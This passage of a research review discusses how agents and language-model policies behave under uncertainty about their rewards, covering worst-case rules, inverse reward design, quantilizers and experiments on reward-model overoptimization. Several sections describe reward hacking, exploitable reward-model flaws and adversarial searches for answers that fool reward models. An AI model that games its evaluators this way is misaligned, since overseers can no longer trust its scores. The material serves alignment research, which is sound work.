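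The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab didn't know the true quality of the answers, so they used scores from a reward model outside the panel as a reference. If that model scores a good answer too low, every judge on the panel appears to have scored it too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like shared error.

Afrin and Shihab's later audit avoided this problem by using 320 school mathematics questions with answers that could be checked exactly. A small model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the researchers tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. On the 120 questions kept for the final test, the full panel picked a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than the average single judge. About 37 per cent of these questions had at least one correct answer among the 32. None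 of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores was reliably better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that this establishes little. The audit covers one task and one weak generator, which got only 3 per cent of its answers right. They also derived a formula that uses real data to certify an upper limit on the error of an answer found by search, but with 80 pairs of answers it gave no useful limit in any of 855 cases. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

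#### Looking for shared error from outside

Asking only about disputed options is a poor way for an agent to discover shared errors. Disagreement may not be the best guide to which examples people should label, either. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab compared a model trained on preference data from the prompts where judges disagreed most with one trained on random prompts. The difference across three training runs slightly favored the first model, but was too uncertain to show a benefit or rule one out.

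An overseer can also check options on which all the hypotheses agree. In Kohli's data, checking 50 of the unanimous answers at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. As with the machine's settings, random checks reveal much less about a strong search. If a shared error affects one plan in 10,000, 50 random checks have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it, but the agent may choose that plan because the error makes it score highest. The overseer would have to check the plans the agent intends to carry out, including undisputed ones, and that uses up the attention that asking only about disputed plans was supposed to save.

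The check must also be independent of the errors it is meant to find. Afrin and Shihab show that two references can reveal the true size of the shared error if their own errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges'. They tried two reward models from different families as references. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which had no exact answer to show which model was right. A human overseer can have the same blind spot as the agent. The fake sandwich looked real to both the camera and the person in the room, so that person would have exposed it by taking a bite, but not by looking again.

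## Theory of caution: avoiding disputed options instead of asking

Instead of asking the overseer about a disputed option, an agent can choose another option that its hypotheses agree on, which takes none of the overseer's time. Several decision rules work this way, and they differ in how much value they give up.

### Choosing by the worst score

The strictest rule judges each plan by the plausible hypothesis that gives it the lowest score. The agent picks the plan *a* that maximizes

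min *h*(*a*), taken over all plausible hypotheses *h*.

If the fallback scores 0 on every hypothesis, this agent never picks a disputed option, because a disputed option's lowest score is below 0. In the number game, 999 has a lowest score of −1 and 19 has a lowest score of 19, so the agent names 19 however far it can search.

Under this rule, the robot also rejects some undisputed plans. The household robot could make soup, which scored 9 on one hypothesis and 3 on the other, or a salad, which scored 5 on both. It picks the salad because the salad's worst score is higher, even though soup has the higher average and scores better than making no lunch on both hypotheses. A robot that first discarded the disputed dishes and then chose the one with the highest average would make the soup.

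The worst score also depends on how many hypotheses the agent consults. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is no lowest score, so the agent has to use a sample. The lowest of 10 sampled scores is typically 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below. A bigger sample therefore makes the agent more cautious even when it has no new evidence of danger. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent limits this effect by ignoring its least probable models. They cite a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that a more extreme rule, planning for the worst return an action could lead to, did more harm than good.

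### A designer who forgot about lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the worst-case rule to a robot whose designer, Alice, overlooked a type of terrain. She wants the robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, so she writes a reward function with only dirt, grass and targets in mind. The robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava.

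The method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward *r* if the behaviour that *r* produces on her training map is good by her true standard:

P(*r* | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that *r* produces in training).

β measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the reward she wrote how probable each candidate true reward is. On a map without lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so both remain plausible. Lava plays the same role here as flavour did in the greenhouse.

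In the experiments, the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava sensor. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the researchers fitted Alice's reward to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains. The robot with inverse reward design still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because uncertain rewards were harder to identify from the classifier's output than from the raw numbers.

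Another version used two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the new map, lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

These are small grid worlds with simple rewards, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work elsewhere. The decision rule is what protected the robot. Having several hypotheses would not have been enough, because maximizing the average reward over all of them is the same as maximizing a single averaged reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such rules as finding actions whose reward varies little across the sampled hypotheses.

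The robot also needs a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter to a planner. Suppose the household robot measures rewards relative to soup instead of no lunch. Soup now scores 0 on both hypotheses, while the salad scores −4 on one and 2 on the other. The robot now chooses soup instead of the salad, because the worst-case rule favours whatever the designers set to zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference, probably because the test maps still had routes much like those in training. This reference would help less on a map without such routes.

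"Inverse Reward Design" concedes that its robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer around a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. The paper expects follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this. It also notes that the method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates, so the method has no defence against an error that all the candidates share.

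### Putting a price on disagreement

A gentler rule lets the agent accept some disagreement if the plan is good enough. The agent maximizes

lead − λ × disagreement,

where λ is the price of one unit of disagreement. The fallback scores 0 by this rule, so a plan can win only if its lead is at least λ times the disagreement about it. With bell-shaped scores, this limits the share of hypotheses that rank the chosen plan below the fallback. The limit is about 46 per cent if λ is 0.1, but only 2 per cent if λ is 2.

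In the greenhouse, a dose *B* of the untested additive had a lead of ln(1 + B) and a disagreement of about *B*. The agent now maximizes ln(1 + B) − λB. An extra unit of additive adds 1/(1 + B) to the lead and costs λ, so the best dose is 1/λ − 1 when λ is below 1, and zero otherwise. If the agent can obtain up to 100 units, the results are:

| Price λ | Dose chosen | Lead | Share of hypotheses that prefer no additive |
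|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.6 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 24% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | none |

With λ = 0.1, the agent stops at 9 units even if it could get a million, so a wider search no longer raises the dose it prefers. At 9 units, it still gets half of the gain available at a dose of 100.

However, the dose of 9 is still disputed, since it is worse than no additive according to 40 per cent of the hypotheses. Changing the penalty can't solve this, because even the tiniest dose is worse than none according to about 16 per cent of them, and that share grows with the dose. An agent that won't accept that much disagreement can't use the additive. The worst-case rule with ten sampled hypotheses gives the same result, because the lowest of ten flavour weights is typically about −1.5, which has the same effect as a penalty of 1.5.

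Both rules do much worse than asking here. If the agent asked about the flavour and then chose between a dose of 100 and none, its expected value would be about 42. The penalized agent with λ = 0.1 gets 2.3.

The penalty also doesn't help once the agent is confidently wrong. After the overseer said that people don't mind the flavour, the lead was ten times the disagreement at every dose. With any penalty weight below 10, the agent therefore still prefers the largest dose, even when that dose ruins the soil.

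### Conservative concepts

Designers can also build caution into the goal. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may count an extremely tiny screwdriver as a screwdriver, and tiny ones may be cheaper to make. The designers would prefer a concept that leads the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

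The concept can also be too narrow. If only the 10,000 scanned objects count as screwdrivers, the system can't make any, because it can't copy one to the precision of the scan. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the set of objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers, which here means those that all plausible hypotheses accept. In the number game, that set is 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It leaves out 9 and 999 but includes 7, 11 and 17, which weren't among the examples given.

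Building such a concept for real objects is difficult. One approach trains one network to make objects, such as screwdrivers, and another to tell them from real examples. The second network may detect differences that the first can't remove, such as a slightly different shade of paint, and so reject good screwdrivers. Another approach adds correctly labeled strange cases to the training data, but people find many of those cases hard to judge, and networks trained this way still misclassify other strange cases. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative" describes a single natural kind of concept.

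### Quantilizers

An agent that stops at the first plan that is good enough can still choose an extreme one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested this approach, acknowledged the flaw. Suppose someone asks a system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the request.

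Jessica Taylor proposed controlling which plans the agent is likely to consider. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as what people usually do, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the danger with a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

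The safety guarantee follows from the way the quantilizer picks. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If the score leaves out some cost, and this hidden cost is never negative, then

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

For example, if one in a million trusted plans causes a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent chooses a disastrous plan at most once in every 10,000 choices on average, while a maximizer might choose one every time.

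*When to use quantilization* describes two further results that Taylor proved. No other rule that concentrates on its preferred plans to the same degree as a quantilizer can guarantee a higher expected score. And no rule that concentrates more heavily on any plan can guarantee as low a cost, because the hidden cost might fall on exactly that plan. A rule that penalizes unusual plans and then maximizes has the same problem, since it still picks a single plan.

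This guarantee does not depend on the agent's hypotheses, so it holds even when they all share an error. If the trusted distribution consists of what growers have done before, it contains no plans with the new additive. The quantilizer therefore never uses the additive, so it gives up the larger harvest but does not damage the soil, even though none of its hypotheses includes soil.

Quantilizing weakens the pull towards poorly understood plans in the noise model, where the best of 10,000 plans was almost always an unusual one. Only about 21 per cent of the plans in the top 1 per cent are unusual, however many plans the agent looks at. But the designers have to choose *q* carefully, because about 96 per cent of the plans in the top 0.1 per cent are unusual.

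They also have to decide what counts as one choice. If the agent quantilizes three successive steps separately with *q* = 1 per cent, a particular sequence of steps can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as before, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a disaster that was originally one in a million.

Taylor and colleagues see the main problem as finding a suitable distribution. A random plan from it has to be safe, and a random plan from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to solve the task. If only one in a billion plans from that distribution would cure a disease, a 1 per cent quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing one.

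The guarantee also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the trusted plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden cost of 1,000. Imitating the trusted distribution breaks even on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 50 per cent could choose only harmful plans if those score higher. *When to use quantilization* concludes that imitation is then the only rule with any guarantee. It considers this assumption appropriate for a fully general, autonomous task, where each action may have large and complex consequences. For narrower tasks, the essay leaves the question to future experiments.

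### Is ordinary averaging cautious enough?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that an agent may not need a special rule for caution. Anyone who adopts the worst-case rule should have a good reason to think it works, he writes, but they could instead build that reason into the agent's hypotheses and probabilities. An agent that maximizes the average score would then take that reason into account, and could still weigh it against other gains.

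In the greenhouse example, the average score kept rising with the dose because the hypotheses about flavour cancelled out. Suppose instead that, according to half of the hypotheses, people enjoy the flavour, but their enjoyment grows more and more slowly, as ln(1 + *B*). According to the other half, people dislike it, and the harm grows in proportion to *B*. With the harvest included, the average score is 1.5 × ln(1 + *B*) − 0.5*B*, which is highest at a dose of 2. An agent that maximizes the average stops there even if it can get more additive, without needing a penalty or a worst-case rule.

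Diminishing returns also make an agent less sensitive to wrong probabilities. An agent with 100 units of effort to divide between two goods, weighted 0.501 and 0.499, puts everything into the first if value is proportional to effort, but splits its effort almost evenly if each good is worth ln(1 + effort). With these logarithmic returns, if the goods matter equally but the agent thinks one matters nine times as much, it still achieves 87 per cent of the possible value. If it leaves one good out entirely, it achieves 59 per cent, and it would do far worse if running out of that good were a catastrophe. This fits Armstrong's claim in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that designers can be a little sloppy about the probabilities, as long as they include every variable that matters.

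Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* argues, more surprisingly, that merely knowing that Goodhart effects exist should change what an agent does. In his example, a factory is supposed to make nails but measures straight pieces of metal. The true goal equals the measure plus an unknown correction. If the agent considers every correction exactly as likely as its opposite, the corrections cancel out, and it maximizes pieces of metal. But the opposite of the real correction would give a goal of twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody expects people to want.

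Suppose the designers tell the agent only that maximizing the measure would leave people worse off than some default policy. This rules out every correction under which maximizing the measure would be better than the default. The remaining corrections no longer cancel out, so the agent no longer maximizes the measure blindly. In the greenhouse, a suspicion that people dislike odd flavours similarly lowered the best dose to 1.

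A commenter replied that the agent would find another policy that scores very high on the measure in an equally bad way. The warning covers only one policy, and it implies very little about others unless the corrections have some structure that links different policies. The response was that nobody should expect too much from a single bit of information.

The reply applies to Armstrong's whole approach, because a strong search tests every part of the agent's beliefs, including the parts meant to make it careful. Suppose the greenhouse agent gives a probability of 1 per cent to one odd hypothesis, under which each unit of flavour is worth 100. That hypothesis alone adds one point per unit to the average and outweighs the half of the hypotheses that predict harm, so the agent goes back to using all the additive it can get. Designers could prevent this by limiting the score a plan can get under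 any hypothesis, but they would then have to set those limits correctly.

The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores extremely optimistic hypotheses but lets an extremely pessimistic one determine the choice, however improbable it is. So Armstrong is right that caution needs a basis, and that a stated reason is better than a blanket rule. His approach is weakest when designers are cautious because they suspect they have left out something they can't name. A quantilizer can use that suspicion if it has a trustworthy distribution to sample from.

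### Agents that don't look for the highest score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 to a premise that all these rules share, which is that an agent searches for whatever plan its evaluator scores highest. Turner thinks this is a bad design and that designers don't have to adopt it.

He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. If she raises a child who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, and the child is clever enough, its best plan is to deceive her. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for plans that would fool anybody's judgment, including its own, because a plan that only seems like hard work doesn't achieve what the child wants.

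People seem to plan like this. They think of a few options, mostly familiar ones, and avoid situations where they expect someone to trick them. In the noise model, an agent that compared only 10 plans seldom picked an unusual one. If Turner is right that capable agents can work with a few well-chosen candidates, optimization pressure need not lead them to disputed plans.

One reply is that the second child still needs some way to recognize hard work. The child learned what hard work is from a limited number of cases, and several ideas of it may fit those cases. These ideas can conflict when an unfamiliar opportunity comes up, such as a machine that does homework, even if the child did not look for the conflict. Wanting to avoid plans that fool its judgment helps only if the child can tell which plans those are.

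Another reply is that the search may happen in whatever process shaped the child's habits, which guide the plans the child considers. If a training process keeps whichever habits lead to the highest scores, it searches for plans that score well even though the trained agent does not. Turner's objection therefore does less than it might seem to weaken the argument about agents that deliberately compare vast numbers of plans. It does show, however, that high capability and a wide search for high scores are separate assumptions.

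### What caution costs

In some situations, enough caution stops an agent from doing anything useful. One example is the machine with 1,024 settings, where the limit could be anywhere from 0 to 1,023. Only 0 is acceptable under every hypothesis, so a worst-case agent never turns the machine on. An agent that ignores the most pessimistic 5 per cent of its hypotheses can go up to 51. The limit is about 512 on average, so this agent gets a tenth of the possible output.

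Such an agent can also stay ineffective forever. If it neither asks about disputed settings nor tries them, it gets no evidence about the limit, and the same hypotheses remain plausible. An overseer would think the agent didn't need help, although it would be as uncertain as before.

In other cases, an agent that searches harder loses less by being cautious. Suppose each hypothesis ranks half of all plans above the fallback, independently of the others. With 4 hypotheses, an agent has an even chance of finding a plan that all of them rank above the fallback after looking at 11 plans. With 10 hypotheses it needs about 700 plans, and with 20 about 730,000, which a capable agent could search. With 50 it would need nearly 800 trillion, although it would need far fewer if the hypotheses tended to agree.

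More search does not help if no undisputed improvement exists. Suppose the fallback is already at a Pareto optimum between two measures, and one hypothesis values only the first measure while another values only the second. Any change is then either disputed or makes things worse, so a worst-case agent always keeps things as they are. This may be reasonable in a well-run hospital, but it also lets one narrow hypothesis block a small sacrifice that nearly all the others consider worthwhile.

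A few questions can recover most of the lost output. Suppose the worst-case agent can ask whether the setting in the middle of the remaining range is acceptable, and after each answer uses the highest setting that is certain to be acceptable. Its average output is 0 with no questions, 256 with one, 384 with two and 448 with three, out of a possible total of about 512. Each question halves the remaining loss, so the overseer can stop answering when the next gain isn't worth the time.

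## Experiments that optimize against several learned rewards

Reward models make it possible to test the claim about optimization pressure. Several reward models trained on the same ratings form a small set of plausible hypotheses, and researchers can measure how far the models disagree while a language model learns to score well on them. Finding out which answers people would have preferred is harder, because a search over thousands of answers per question would need more human ratings than anyone could afford.

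Many experiments use a large reward model as a stand-in for human values and treat its scores as correct, or "gold". Researchers use these scores to label the better answer in each of thousands of pairs, then train smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimize a language model, called the policy, against the proxies and use the gold model to check whether the policy's answers really improved.

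The researchers optimize either by best-of-n selection, in which a proxy picks one of n answers, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which begins at zero and grows as the optimized policy shifts toward answers the starting policy rarely gives. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 8.4 for 12,500.

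### Overoptimization curves

In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues learned reward functions for Atari games from human feedback, then froze them and trained new agents on them. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues recount in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a new agent could fail even though the original one had behaved well. The original agent learned alongside its reward function, so people could correct the function by rating the agent's latest behaviour, but these corrections stopped once the function was frozen.

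In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the gold-score design and measured the whole course of the failure. The gold score at first rises with the proxy score, then levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. This is overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with

gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

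where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. Whatever the constants, this curve returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance of its peak. A policy that goes that far has lost everything it gained.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less from optimization but reached their peak at about the same KL divergence from the initial policy as smaller ones. The more capable policies therefore didn't overoptimize sooner.

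*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The same formula fits how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

How far a policy can safely go depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It selected from *n* answers to each of 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any *n*. This peak grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons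 comes by about 10,000. Plain ln *M* fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, but linear growth in *M* fits badly for every proxy.

Their theory explains why the returns diminish so quickly. If the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, this limit stops rising. Since *K* is about ln n for best-of-n, the number of answers worth searching grows at most about as fast as the number of comparisons. This is the race between answers and search again, in a model where a verdict on one answer says nothing about any answer outside the comparison. Real proxies do generalize to new answers, and their peaks still grew in the way the theory predicts.

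These studies establish that a learned measure diverges from its target under optimization pressure. But they optimize only one measure at a time, so we can only infer whether several hypotheses would have disagreed about the bad answers.

### Measuring disagreement during optimization

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured agreement between reward models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size. For summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's replies, they trained the reward models on human preferences. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

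The reward models agreed much less about the answers that a search selected. When one model picked the best of several answers, the others scored its choice lower than it did. Models with a different pretraining seed scored the choice much lower than models with the same seed did, and this gap did not disappear in larger models. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

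The researchers also measured how much the reward models agreed during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries of each post and compared how pairs of models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the initial policy was weak.

The claim predicts this, but part of the effect is the optimizer's curse in the model used to pick answers. Suppose two models' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. If one model scores an answer 3 standard deviations above average, the other will, on average, score it only 1.5 above, even if the models' errors are no larger for good answers than for bad ones.

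The rank correlations could also have fallen even if the reward models' errors did not grow. Training may make a policy's answers more alike, and reward models agree less on how to rank answers of nearly equal quality. If true quality has a variance of 4 and each model's independent error has a variance of 1, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the variance in quality shrinks to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, although the errors are no larger.

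An agent with several hypotheses would normally maximize their average rather than follow only one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and an ensemble of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. They recorded the variance of the five scores as reinforcement learning raised the average.

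The variance almost tripled. In a second version, the researchers deliberately reversed a quarter of the training labels, because human raters disagree about that often. The variance then started much higher and rose to about 2.5 times its initial value. Measured by the standard deviation, disagreement rose by roughly 70 per cent in the first version and 60 per cent in the second.

This increase in disagreement is better evidence for the claim. If scores are normally distributed, choosing answers by their average score does not by itself raise disagreement, so chance in the selection can't easily explain the increase. The policy had probably moved to answers on which the proxies really differed more.

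But a 70 per cent increase in variance is modest, and it doesn't show that the answers became more disputed, because the average score also rose during training. The variance alone can't show whether disagreement grew faster than the lead over the fallback.

Coste and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the penalty limited the growth in variance to about 20 per cent and led to a higher gold score than the plain average did. So the policy could find good answers on which the proxies mostly agreed, but the plain average gave it no reason to prefer them.

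Neither study tests whether disagreement about a particular answer predicts how bad that answer is. Coste and colleagues compared whole training runs, and those with less disagreement had better gold scores. A penalty could improve a run in other ways, for example by slowing it down.

### How much the ensembles helped

An ensemble can also help when nobody looks at its disagreement. McKinney and colleagues built a small environment with two rooms joined by a doorway and rewarded an agent for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely left that room, so the data contained little information about the other one. They froze the learned reward and worked out the best policy for it from scratch, as in the Atari test.

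With a single reward model, some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned next to nothing. The reward model had sometimes given a high score to a place the data had never covered, and the new policy went there. When the reward was the average of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent over 20 runs. If only one of the five models gives a false score of 10, the average rises by 2, which may be too little to attract the policy. McKinney and colleagues compared the highest learned rewards with and without the ensemble. They inferred that false peaks differ between models, but did not test whether disagreement between models indicates error.

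Another of their experiments suggests that plans don't have to be extreme to lie outside the data. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and varied how much it practiced between rounds of feedback. More practice made the original agent better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. This is probably because a skilled agent supplies examples of good running but few of the clumsy stages before it. A new agent would then start where the reward model has little data, even without searching for anything unusual. The effect was not clear in the simpler environments.

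Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a typical single proxy, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In direct comparisons by gold score, however, answers chosen with the variance penalty beat those chosen by single proxies only 57 per cent of the time with clean labels and 58 per cent with noisy ones.

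Best-of-n selection showed no overoptimization with the two cautious rules, but it did with the plain average when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

Ordinary tests on familiar answers did not show which proxies were vulnerable to search. Optimizing against the single proxy with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with better losses did.

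Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. When a single reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick above the starting policy's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one with five different pretraining seeds raised it to 90 per cent. Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model. This happened most often with single models and least often with the more varied ensembles.

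The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble and probably shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they saw more reward hacking.

They also identified five habits that spread during training because every member of the ensemble rewarded them:

- The share of assistant replies in list format rose to roughly half. It was about 8 per cent in the human data, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
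- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The ensemble members shared these errors, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Afrin and Shihab's audits point to the same problem.

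The sample answers from Coste and colleagues include a probable example. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with the variance penalty named the right one but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. Reward models with 44 million parameters are unlikely to have learned the airport's location, so all five could fail to penalize the mistake.

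An ensemble is more varied when its reward models come from different pretraining runs, but those runs take a lot of compute. Designs that need less compute put several scoring heads on one shared network or train small adapters for it. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters worked better than heads against reward hacking. In both designs, the ensemble members still share the same pretraining, which limited variety in the Google experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

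### Searching for disputed answers on purpose

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for answers on which two reward models disagree. In their method, Adv-RM, the policy must write answers that the first model, the target, scores above the starting policy's average. Among those answers, it gets more reward for ones that the second model scores low.

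They first considered rewarding the spread between the two scores, but this could lead to answers that both models liked to different degrees, as with the household robot's soup. So they gave the second model's score about ten times the weight of the target's, which steers the search towards answers that the second model rejects. An attack passed their strict test if the target scored the answer above average and the gold model put it near the bottom. With the unequal weights, 93 per cent of attacks passed, compared with only 16 per cent with equal weights, so a large disagreement alone was a poor guide to bad answers.

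Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred one answer and people preferred the other. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary policies against each reward model for three times the training length that gave the best results. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method.

| Reward model attacked | Success of ordinary overoptimization | Success of Adv-RM |
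|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 favored answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another. That fits Adv-RM's method, which looks for errors the second model does not share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses answers that both models overrate.

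The table only partly supports the claim. A small policy could learn to write bad answers with good scores for almost every prompt, but ordinary optimization found such answers only about a fifth of the time. Bukharin and colleagues report that overoptimized policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

A longer search might have found more of the bad answers. The claim concerns the plan an agent ranks highest, but Adv-RM only requires the target's score to be above average, so the answers it finds may not be near the top of the target's ranking.

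The results also depended on the judge. People confirmed 83 per cent of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 per cent and Llama 405B only 24 per cent. Llama 405B confirmed 99 per cent of the attacks on Skywork and 82 per cent of those on Nemotron-4. Its low rate on Llama-Nemotron, which belongs to the same model family, may be another case of shared error.

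#### When disagreement tracks error

Bukharin and colleagues also trained two proxies on gold labels with different random seeds and calculated the correlation between the proxies' disagreement on individual answers and the answers' gold scores. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from the adversarial policy. The target scored both sets of answers about equally, so its scores don't explain the difference.

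Disagreement therefore gave almost no information about the quality of ordinary answers, but it was a fairly good sign of low quality once a search had pushed it far above normal. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that a constant penalty on disagreement mostly adds noise while disagreement is low. This is compatible with the benefits Coste and colleagues found, because their long training runs raised disagreement well above its starting level.

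The −0.70 correlation is hard to interpret, partly because the paper uses one symbol for both the plain spread and the weighted difference that the search maximizes. If the correlation uses the weighted difference, the measure consists mostly of the second model's low score, and the correlation partly shows that the second model could recognize bad answers. The adversarial policy also sought out disagreement, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement tracks error along the overoptimization curve of an ordinary policy, which would encounter disagreement only incidentally.

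#### Repairing the reward model

The disputed adversarial answers were useful as training data. The researchers trained a new reward model on the human preferences plus about 1,000 pairs that each marked an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one. Nobody rated these pairs; the researchers assumed that the adversarial answer was worse, which the human checks had mostly confirmed.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the version with a gold model, the best score rose only a little, and the main benefit was that the score no longer collapsed afterwards. The process used about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

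This is encouraging for an overseer with limited time. The failures came in types, such as missing punctuation, and a modest number of examples settled each type for many prompts, as one answer about flavour did for every dose in the greenhouse. But the test ended when this attacker failed, and a stronger one might find new types. The researchers could also assume that the disputed answers were bad only because they were so plainly bad. If an agent's disputed plans were sometimes excellent, the same assumption would rule out the excellent ones too.

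### Policies that have to agree

Pessimism also works without reward models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate groups and trains one policy on each. The combined policy bases each answer's probability on the lowest probability any of these policies gives it, so an answer is likely only if it is likely under all of them.

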